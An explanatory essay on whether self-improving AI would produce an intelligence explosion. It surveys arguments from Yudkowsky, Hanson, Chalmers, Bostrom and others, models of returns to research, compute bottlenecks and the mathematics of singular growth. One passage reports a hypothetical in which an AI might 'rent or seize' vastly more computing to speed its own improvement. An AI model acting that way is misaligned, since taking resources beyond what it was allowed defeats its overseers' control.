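Yudkowsky guessed that the main bottleneck would be the program's understanding of its own architecture. This understanding would let the program give itself new abilities instead of only making its existing parts work better. He cited AI researcher Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which improved its own rules of thumb but could not program itself to work in new fields. He expected architecture to be the last bottleneck before a rapid rise past the human level, though he attached "no great force" to that guess.

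Hanson replied on the Extropians list the next day. He wrote that humans have been improving themselves in many ways for a long time, and that their experience suggests smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but this advantage is offset because people make the easy, valuable improvements first. He added that growth comes from the whole economy rather than from one creature working on itself, and that most of it comes from many small improvements. He asked why an isolated seed AI would find a very long stream of big, easy ones.

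Yudkowsky answered that nothing in nature had ever improved itself in the relevant sense. He described evolution's improvement of humans as "A" being optimised by "B", whereas a seed AI would be "C" being optimised by "C". Each gain in intelligence would either add enough efficiency to keep the process going or not, so progress would be either very easy or very hard. He therefore predicted "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only where humans intervened or added computing power. He thought the history of AI showed the same pattern, with a few big successes, such as neural networks and EURISKO, among many failures.

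Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* that if most progress in AI had come from half a dozen big insights, someone could write them all on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as anyone else. But expertise takes years of reading and experience. Lenat had concluded from his own work on EURISKO that researchers had found most of the big wins and now needed to collect many small pieces of knowledge.

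Yudkowsky replied that the central idea of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand, and that Lenat's later project, Cyc, had failed at collecting knowledge. The relativity example shows that a big insight can exist even if it is hard to explain in a page. It also supports Hanson's side, because Yudkowsky agreed that the insight fits into a structure made up largely of small ones. A machine that needs such a structure for each breakthrough has a lot of slow work to do between breakthroughs.

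Hanson also distinguished a jump in the *level* of something from a jump in how fast it grows. He thought human history contained only jumps in growth rates. Even if early modern humans made a sudden breakthrough, their numbers did not multiply by a hundred within a few years. If the same held for a series of machines, the steps might suddenly start to grow faster, but no single step would be enormous.

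Hanson's *Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?* (1998) gives a reason why a large gain in one ability may add little overall. In its example, most of what consumers pay for electricity is for transporting it, so even if generating it became almost free, the short-term effect on the economy would be small. Similarly, a machine that is ten times better at writing code may be only slightly better at building its successor if most of the work lies elsewhere. But the paper does not show that returns must fall. Better technology makes the remaining projects more rewarding, while the best projects are done first, and Hanson concedes that the balance may rise or fall over time. His criticism of the seed AI depends on the same balance, so it shows that a long run of large steps needs an explanation, but does not rule one out.

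### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, but he kept the idea that self-improvement either stalls or takes off. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking a mind gets back when it spends its thinking on getting larger or faster hardware, or better algorithms. He quoted Chalmers's proportionality thesis as a statement of the problem.

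To introduce it, he described a nuclear reactor, while stressing that he was not arguing by analogy. Each neutron in a pile of uranium can split an atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The output grew this slowly because the reaction relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

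Yudkowsky described three scenarios for minds. In an "intelligence fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. With base-2 logarithms, for example, 1,024 units of work return 10. Reinvesting that return raises the total to 1,034 units, which return 10.014, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth that was already exponential. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, and a machine can reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. Yudkowsky defended this last scenario, partly with evidence from human evolution.

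One can apply k to the steps in a series by supposing that each point one generation gains leads to k points for the next. A series that starts at 100 with a first gain of 10 reaches 600 after 50 generations if k is exactly 1, because every step is 10 points. If k is 1.1, it passes 11,700 in the same number of generations, and if k is 0.9, it never passes 200. In points, the proportionality thesis is that k is at least 1. Constant steps require k to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

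A constant k above 1 produces steady proportional growth, though, without sudden jumps. With k at 1.1, for example, the series grows by exactly 10% every generation. Yudkowsky expects jumps because k would change as the machine improves. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives several reasons it might change. The machine might learn to do AI theory as well as human researchers. Or it might be improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years, and then rent or seize thousands of times as much computing. Even if 10,000 times the computing made it improve only 10 times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system. Because each gain feeds into the next, small irregularities would grow into large ones.

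In the same essay, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving system should either peter out or "go FOOM", his term for an extremely rapid rise. Slow, smooth growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. One commenter called this a false dichotomy, arguing that an exponential can have any growth rate and that no line separates fast from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gradual rise when he had said that nobody could predict the course of events mathematically. He replied that one can estimate the size of a keyhole without knowing exactly where an asteroid will go. He claimed that only a narrow range of the speeds at which an AI might improve would look gradual to humans.

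How unlikely that range is depends on whether anything steers growth towards it. Hanson's account suggests that something might, because growing ability and harder remaining problems push growth in opposite directions. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades while people's knowledge and tools changed enormously. Yudkowsky answers that the human brain, which did the work, stayed roughly constant, and that a machine improving its own brain would remove whatever kept growth steady. He may be right, but this is a prediction about AI research, and the keyhole comparison does not show how likely it is.

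Chalmers and Yudkowsky differ partly because Chalmers counts generations, while Yudkowsky mostly describes what happens over time. A series that gains 10% every generation would look sudden if each generation took a day and stalled if each took a century. Chalmers's δ is also a minimum rather than a forecast, so his argument allows for sudden leaps as well as even steps, and he expected that steps could grow.

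Chalmers's induction stops if one machine in the series cannot build a successor at least δ better, whereas Yudkowsky expects a seed AI to hit bottlenecks and perhaps get through them with more time or computing. Neither had measurements of how much one generation's gain adds to the next. In 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examined a version of this question, using a model of AI research to assess whether the feedback from AI that improves AI software is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research effort.

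## How much of a gain one generation passes on to the next

A more capable AI should be able to do more and better research than its maker. But its maker will already have found the easiest improvements. Whether the steps grow or shrink depends on which effect is stronger.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the two in a short formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

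Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort, but a system that does most of the work on its successor supplies more effort as it becomes more intelligent.

Suppose a system starts at 100, gains about 10 points in its first year, and puts in design effort proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system keeps gaining about 10% a year. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains 10 points every year. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, the yearly gains shrink in points as well as in percentage terms. If recalcitrance falls, the yearly gains grow even as a percentage.

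Every answer therefore corresponds to some pattern of recalcitrance. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low near the human level, for example if a single missing insight were all that held back an otherwise ready system. But the formula does not specify how recalcitrance changes, and nobody can measure it directly.

### Jones's equation

Most recent attempts to put numbers on the two effects start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. In the notation of Forethought's August 2026 paper by Toby Ord, the equation is

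Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

For Jones, A is the level of technology. In models of AI it is usually software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing yields. Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. (It has nothing to do with Chalmers's δ.)

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because some of the researchers repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating.

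The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts that percentage by 24%, although the absolute gains still grow. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, and if β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink.

With β above zero, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. Jones's explanation for the growth of the 20th century was that the population, and with it the number of researchers, kept rising. AI could have the same effect much faster, because better software provides more researchers. If a company's computers can run 1,000 AI researchers, they can run 2,000 once the software is twice as efficient. The amount of labour is then the amount of computing, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in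 place of L gives

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate. If the amount of computing is fixed, this rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes six.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | First ten together |
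|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 35 |
| λ = β | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 60 |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 20.9 | 121 |

In the top row, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. The times shrink so quickly that they add up to only 46 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency, so something would have to stop the process before then. In the bottom row, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

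In the bottom row, however, efficiency has no ceiling. In the long run it grows as the fifth power of time, so doubling the elapsed time multiplies efficiency by about 32. By contrast, the series in the previous section, where each point gained led to only 0.9 points for the next generation, never passed 200. If a generation is defined as a fixed number of months, the steps in the bottom row shrink in percent but grow in absolute terms.

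### One number for the two forces

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, expresses the balance as a returns parameter, r. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. In Jones's equation, r is λ divided by β, which gives 1.5 for the top row of the table and 0.67 for the bottom row.

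Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1+λ−β, which gives 1.2 and 0.8. Both quantities equal 1 when λ equals β, so either shows whether progress speeds up or slows down, but their other values are not interchangeable. An r of 1.5 in Ord's sense means each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, compared with 13% in the top row. From here on, r means Eth and Davidson's quantity.

Eth and Davidson give an example in which AI researchers each write one paper a month. At first the hardware can run one researcher, who doubles efficiency after two papers, or two months. The hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and r is about 0.63. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, r is about 1.7, and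 the total time approaches eight months as the doublings continue. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the number of researchers doubles each time while the number of papers needed grows by only half.

Progress can be fast even as it slows. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. If r is 3 instead, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

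These figures leave out duplicated effort, which lowers λ and also affects the pace. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last if λ is 1, and 13% less if λ is 0.6. Nobody knows what λ would be for an AI workforce. A thousand copies of one model may share the same blind spots, which would lower λ, although their owners could train them differently.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research, because the equation also applies to human researchers. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many kinds of computer algorithm in which the median efficiency gain was 28% a year. As a measure of research effort, employment in US programming jobs and the number of computing degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an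 r of 4. Eth and Davidson recommend treating this figure with particular caution.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, then at the research group Epoch AI, produced more careful estimates in 2024. Their central estimates were about 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how much data game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson report an Epoch estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

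Eth and Davidson raised these figures because the figures omit some kinds of progress. Techniques applied after a model's main training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities might double it again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments, and researchers in a purely software-driven explosion would not. These adjustments are large compared with the distance between the raw estimates and 1, and they rest mostly on judgement.

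Later estimates of r are also close to 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates progress after AI has taken over AI research, assuming that computing power for experiments stays constant. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for language models and image recognition. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the newest estimate, and most of the numbers below come from its comparison of published estimates.

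| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought (March 2025) | Several, with adjustments | none given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
| Forethought (later in 2025) | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
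| Tadepalli (October 2026) | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of the table's single-field ranges lies entirely on one side of 1. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it.

Tadepalli's calculation shows that much of the uncertainty comes from how efficiency is measured. The staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 on the logarithmic scale that economists use for growth rates. Efficiency grew by 0.92 on the same scale, and dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07. But the 0.92 pools four different measurements. Efficiency grew by 1.17 when measured by the computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, by 0.99 when measured by the computing needed to train language models, and by 0.92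 in image recognition. The fourth measurement, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing, gives 0.09. Used alone, the first would put r at 1.36 and the last at 0.10.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put r at about 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They also cite Ho's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1. But companies now do much more research with AI, so research effort may be growing faster than staff numbers. If it grew sixfold a year while efficiency tripled, r would be only 0.6.

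A single r also leaves out feedback through the rest of the economy. In 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a model in which research in one field speeds up research in others, and more output pays for more computing. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. In their version, progress can accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to sustain acceleration alone, because loops through data and computing add to it. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the others added 0.4, the total would be 1.1, enough for acceleration. But the extra loops are slower, because companies have to earn the money and obtain the chips.

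The value of r can also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of a system than others. Suppose a system has two parts that each take one unit of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, so the whole system becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement to that part cuts the total to 1.01, a gain of only 9%. Unless AI learns to improve the first part too, the steps shrink towards zero.

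*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also allows rising difficulty to end a period of acceleration. In its model of several organisations, the field as a whole can accelerate if companies share their improvements, even though none of them could do so alone. Estimates for one company would miss this possibility.

### Whether computing for experiments caps the gains

AI researchers learn much of what they know by running experiments, which take a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. If software improves while hardware stays fixed, there may soon be far too many AI researchers for the available computing to test all their ideas.

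Epoch AI has made this objection using a standard economic formula for how two inputs combine. With equal weight on each input, it is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the speed of progress, K is computing for experiments and L is research labour, all set to 1 at the start. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, extra labour can raise the speed only up to a limit. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes as labour grows while computing stays fixed.

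| Labour multiplied by | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no maximum | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch took its value of ρ, about −0.4, from a study of US manufacturing. Epoch concluded that such a value would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

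A maximum speed matters because ideas keep getting harder to find. Once extra labour no longer helps, the amount of effective research in Jones's equation is fixed, and no feedback offsets β. If β is 0.4, each doubling would then take 32% longer than the last, however capable the researchers had become.

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives maximum speeds of roughly 2 to 100 times the current pace. He considers a maximum below 10 times implausible because unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn from smaller ones and optimise every part of the software. Extra workers in a washing machine factory couldn't improve production in comparable ways. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely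 between −0.2 and 0.

He also argues that manufacturing data are a poor guide because the ratio of labour to capital in them changes by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. The data show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over long periods, firms find new ways of working that make better use of whichever input is plentiful, and AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

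Davidson's strongest argument is that experiments are the essential input, not computing. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs grow. A sceptic can answer that only experiments on models close in size to the largest matter, and better software does not make more of those possible. Davidson points out that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing. If they were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

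That is good evidence against an extreme bottleneck, but it does not show that small experiments will always be enough. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements worked mainly at large scales, which also explains the fourth measurement in Tadepalli's calculation. In their extreme example, capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where T is the amount of training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also grows.

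Davidson thinks that a ρ between −0.2 and 0 would make little difference in the early stages, when AI labour is up to 1,000 times the human contribution. But by the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. He puts the chance of a software-driven explosion despite limited computing at 10–40%. An explosion here means software gains within a year that are worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training computing.

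Neither side has a direct measurement of ρ for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but the results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Tadepalli's r of 1.07 doesn't help estimate ρ either, because the model behind it leaves out computing for experiments.

### Evidence from the history of technology

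Thorstad, who rejects Chalmers's approach, doubts that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, partly because of diminishing returns. Computer chips are a well-known example of ideas getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but in 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues reported that a doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start.

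The same figures put r at about 5, since transistor counts doubled about 20 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, though it warns that these may be too high. So research can get much harder while returns stay well above the threshold. Chip progress did not become explosive, because the chips were not doing the research. Estimates of r for software are much closer to 1, so this argument gives less support to an explosion in software.

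Thorstad's other example, the growth in computer hardware, is harder to answer. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for fifty years, an increase of about 33 million times, but machines did not become nearly that much more intelligent. If intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it, then even explosive growth in resources might produce only modest steps in intelligence.

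The comparison requires a scale that gives "33 million times as intelligent" a meaning, and no accepted scale of intelligence does. More transistors also do little without software that can use them. Eth and Davidson describe GPT-3 as basically a larger version of GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced babble. More computing brought new abilities in that case, but Thorstad's example is still a good reason not to assume that intelligence rises in proportion to computing. The models based on r do not show how intelligence depends on computing.

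Davidson and a co-author defended the hypothesis against such criticisms in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They argue that a weak version of it is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also present evidence from machine learning that returns could be high enough for rapid growth. This narrows the disagreement, because diminishing returns count against an explosion only if they are steep enough to outweigh the growth in AI labour. Thorstad can reply that the evidence for high returns is weak, and the wide ranges for r support him.

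In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued more broadly from history. He regards science as a system that already improves itself, because its discoveries provide better tools for making more. Its resources have grown exponentially, with more scientists, more money and much better computers. Yet by his account science has advanced only about linearly, because each new discovery takes more effort and larger groups of researchers find it harder to share what they know. He expected the same of self-improving AI.

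In his reply later that year, Yudkowsky largely agreed about the recent record of science but blamed it on human institutions. He argued that bureaucracies hinder their own work, and he would not expect a single unified mind to do the same. He also suggested that physics might be running out of accessible discoveries, which would not mean technology was near its limits.

In Jones's terms, Yudkowsky's first point is about λ and his second about β. Replacing a large organisation with a well-coordinated mind could greatly reduce duplicated effort. It would not make the remaining discoveries easier to find, though a mind that needs less effort for each discovery would get further before discoveries ran out. Yudkowsky's explanation would be more convincing if well-run institutions had avoided the slowdown, but the steep rise in the effort put into improving chips shows that successful industries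 are affected too.

As with chess ratings, whether science has advanced linearly depends on the scale. Twenty doublings of the number of transistors can be counted as 20 equal steps or as a millionfold increase, so Chollet's linear progress and an r of 5 could describe the same history.

### From efficiency to intelligence

Ord pointed out that models of this kind do not describe an explosion in intelligence. In the simplest one, ten doublings of efficiency multiply the number of researchers by 1,024 without making any of them more intelligent. Eth and Davidson's definition of r includes new abilities, but it counts them by how much research labour they are worth, and most of the data measure only efficiency.

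Tadepalli objects to treating quantity and quality as interchangeable. If they were, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord expects the real process to be at least as fast as the efficiency models suggest, since AI researchers could always work on raising intelligence instead if that were more productive. This gives a lower limit on overall progress, but the next generation might still be no more intelligent than the last.

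Tadepalli therefore models ability separately, as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and estimates its growth from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete. Each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The estimated returns on ability are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion requires both to be above 1. Otherwise, efficient AI would have to wait for humans to do the tasks it can't, or AI that could do every task would be limited by how many copies could run. Both were above 1 in 49% of simulations, a figure that Tadepalli does not treat as a forecast.

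This measure of ability counts only tasks that humans can already do, which is a serious gap for steps beyond the human level. If one generation does all of these tasks and the next does them far better, the model treats the improvement as a gain in efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues use an open-ended scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. They estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Given an r of about 1, they calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point led to at least 15% more research effort. Models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026. Even if AI had made research four times as productive over that period, which they consider an overestimate, the increase would be only 9% per point. They expect this figure to rise as models improve.

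They also separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones useful elsewhere, such as judgement, much as Chalmers separated G from H. Efficiency could grow faster and faster while the steps in broad ability stayed the same size or shrank.

Equal proportional gains in efficiency have so far raised the index by roughly equal numbers of points. If that continued, each step would still be 4.5 points, and r would determine only how quickly one step followed another.

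## How long each generation takes

An observer would see both how much each generation improved and how long it took. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge expected machines of greater than human intelligence to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". This could be true whether the steps in intelligence grew, shrank or stayed the same size.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an early model of such a speed-up in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The price of a given amount of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the speed of this fall was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once artificial scientists had doubled the workforce, prices would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make prices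 fall faster still.

In Ord's simpler version of the idea, AI researchers do all the work of improving computers, and the first doubling of computing speed takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The tenth takes 34 hours and the twentieth two minutes. The times add up to four years, at which point the model gives infinite speed.

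Every step in this series doubles speed. If each one took two years, speed would only quadruple in four years, so the difference comes entirely from how long each step takes.

Solomonoff's version is slower because a yearly budget limits spending on machines. If that budget buys, at starting prices, computing power equal to that of the whole human community of computer scientists, his equations reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point. Prices had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. Still, he thought the artificial community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

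The weak point is the assumption that chip research speeds up in proportion to the researchers' speed or numbers. *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers receive computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they gain speed but learn nothing about the design. According to the essay, expecting chips to improve ten times as fast would be very wrong. Yudkowsky had used a similar story, with doublings that start at eighteen months, but in September 1998 he called it an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible scenario. Nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever, and the story included gains in speed but not in intelligence.

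### How fast the machines have to speed up

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much the result depends on Solomonoff's assumption. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power and that computers produce all new knowledge. Both quantities then become infinite at a fixed date. He thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. If computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If it grows as the square of knowledge, both quantities again become infinite at a fixed date.

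The same contrast appears when one counts generations. If the first generation takes a year and the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the total time grows without limit. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast, they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 1.64 years. In the second case, speed rises by 300% in the first step, but by only 21% from the tenth generation to the eleventh and 2% from the hundredth to the next. So the percentage gains can shrink towards zero while infinitely many generations still fit into a finite time.

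Hal Finney, who had posted similar mathematics to the Extropians list, doubted in 1999 that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and difficulty in coordinating more and more computers and people.

Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the border between exponential growth and infinity. He let a quantity x grow at a rate equal to x raised to some power. If the power is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is 2, x becomes infinite after one unit of time. Powers closer to 1 postpone the date without removing it, to 10 units for a power of 1.1 and 100 for a power of 1.01. (In Jones's equation, with AI doing the research, the power is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.)

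Moravec then found a kind of growth faster than any exponential that never becomes infinite. If x grows at the rate x(1 + log x), its logarithm grows exponentially. Ord suggests this might happen in AI research if x is the number of researchers and the logarithm comes from each one benefiting slightly from the work of all the others. Kurzweil, though associated with the word "singularity", also preferred growth of this kind, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

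Growth is *singular* if it passes every finite level before a fixed date, but it can be slower than non-singular growth until just before that date. For example, Moravec's quantity with a power of 1.1 becomes infinite after 10 years, while the logarithmic version never does. Both start at 1 and grow at the same rate at first. After nine years, the singular one has reached ten billion, while the logarithmic one is a number with more than 3,500 digits. The singular one overtakes it only in the last tiny fraction of a second before becoming infinite.

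### What smooth equations leave out

All these equations are smooth, so any gain in ability immediately speeds up research, which leads to further gains. Real improvements take time to feed back because someone has to design the next system, build or train it, and put it to work.

Ord's paper for Forethought compares successive generations of AI to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The sound travels through the air to the microphone, down the wire and out of the speaker again, a little louder each time. If the two were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second each. A smooth curve describes steps that short well enough, but it may be a poor description of AI progress, where a step can last months or years.

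Suppose ability starts at 1 and the gain equals the square of current ability. If ability grows smoothly, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each generation instead takes a year and the gain arrives at the end of it, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After ten years it has 209 digits. This growth is extremely fast, but the delay keeps ability finite at every date.

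If every generation takes the same time, no rule for the size of the steps can make intelligence infinite by a given date, because only finitely many generations finish before then and each adds a finite amount. Ord compares this with compound interest. A bank that compounds daily pays more than one that compounds yearly, but singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, requires gains to compound infinitely often within that time.

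This affects the previous section's table of doublings, whose top row has infinitely many doublings in 46 months. Doubling time can shrink even when generation time does not. In the series just described, ability doubles every 2.2 months on average during the fourth year and every 17 days during the sixth, though every generation takes a year. If AI research also has a minimum generation time, efficiency may still double faster and faster for a while, but infinitely many doublings no longer fit into 46 months.

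### Two totals

Ord allows each generation to have its own length and proves that growth is singular exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the increments add up to an infinite one.

The proof takes three steps. If the generation times have an infinite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so ability on that date is finite. If the increments have a finite total, ability can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many generations there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the increments have an infinite total, every generation finishes before some fixed date, and the increments together exceed any given level.

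The theorem holds if the steps are constant, or even if they shrink, provided that they shrink slowly enough for their total to grow without limit. The table shows four series that start at 100 with a first step of 10, each under three different assumptions about how long each generation takes. The first generation always takes a year.

| Steps | Every generation takes a year | The nth generation takes 1/n years | Each generation takes half as long as the last |
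|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2.5 … (halving) | levels off at 120 | levels off at 120, sooner | reaches 120 after two years |
| 10 divided by n | slower and slower growth, without limit | a straight line, 10 points a year | passes every level within two years |
| +10 each time | a straight line | exponential growth | passes every level within two years |
| +10% each time | exponential growth | faster than exponential | passes every level within two years |

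A graph of ability over time does not by itself show how much each generation improves on the last, because generations may take different lengths of time. If ability rises in a straight line, the steps could be constant and evenly spaced, or they could be shrinking and coming faster. If it grows exponentially, each generation could be adding 10% in the same amount of time, or each could be adding the same 10 points in less time than the one before.

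If either condition fails, the other cannot make up for it. In one of Ord's two extreme examples, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies ability A by 2 to the power A. Ability goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then, after two years and one month, to a number with 620 digits. One generation later, the number of digits is itself a 620-digit number. Mathematicians call this growth tetrational, but it is not singular, because the generation times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no finite total.

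In the other example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. This example is singular because the times add up to about 100.6 years, while the increments, like those of the 10/n series, add up without limit. For decades, though, the growth would look unremarkable. Ability has risen by about 69 points after 50 years, 225 after 90 and 516 after 100, and then it passes every finite level in the last seven months.

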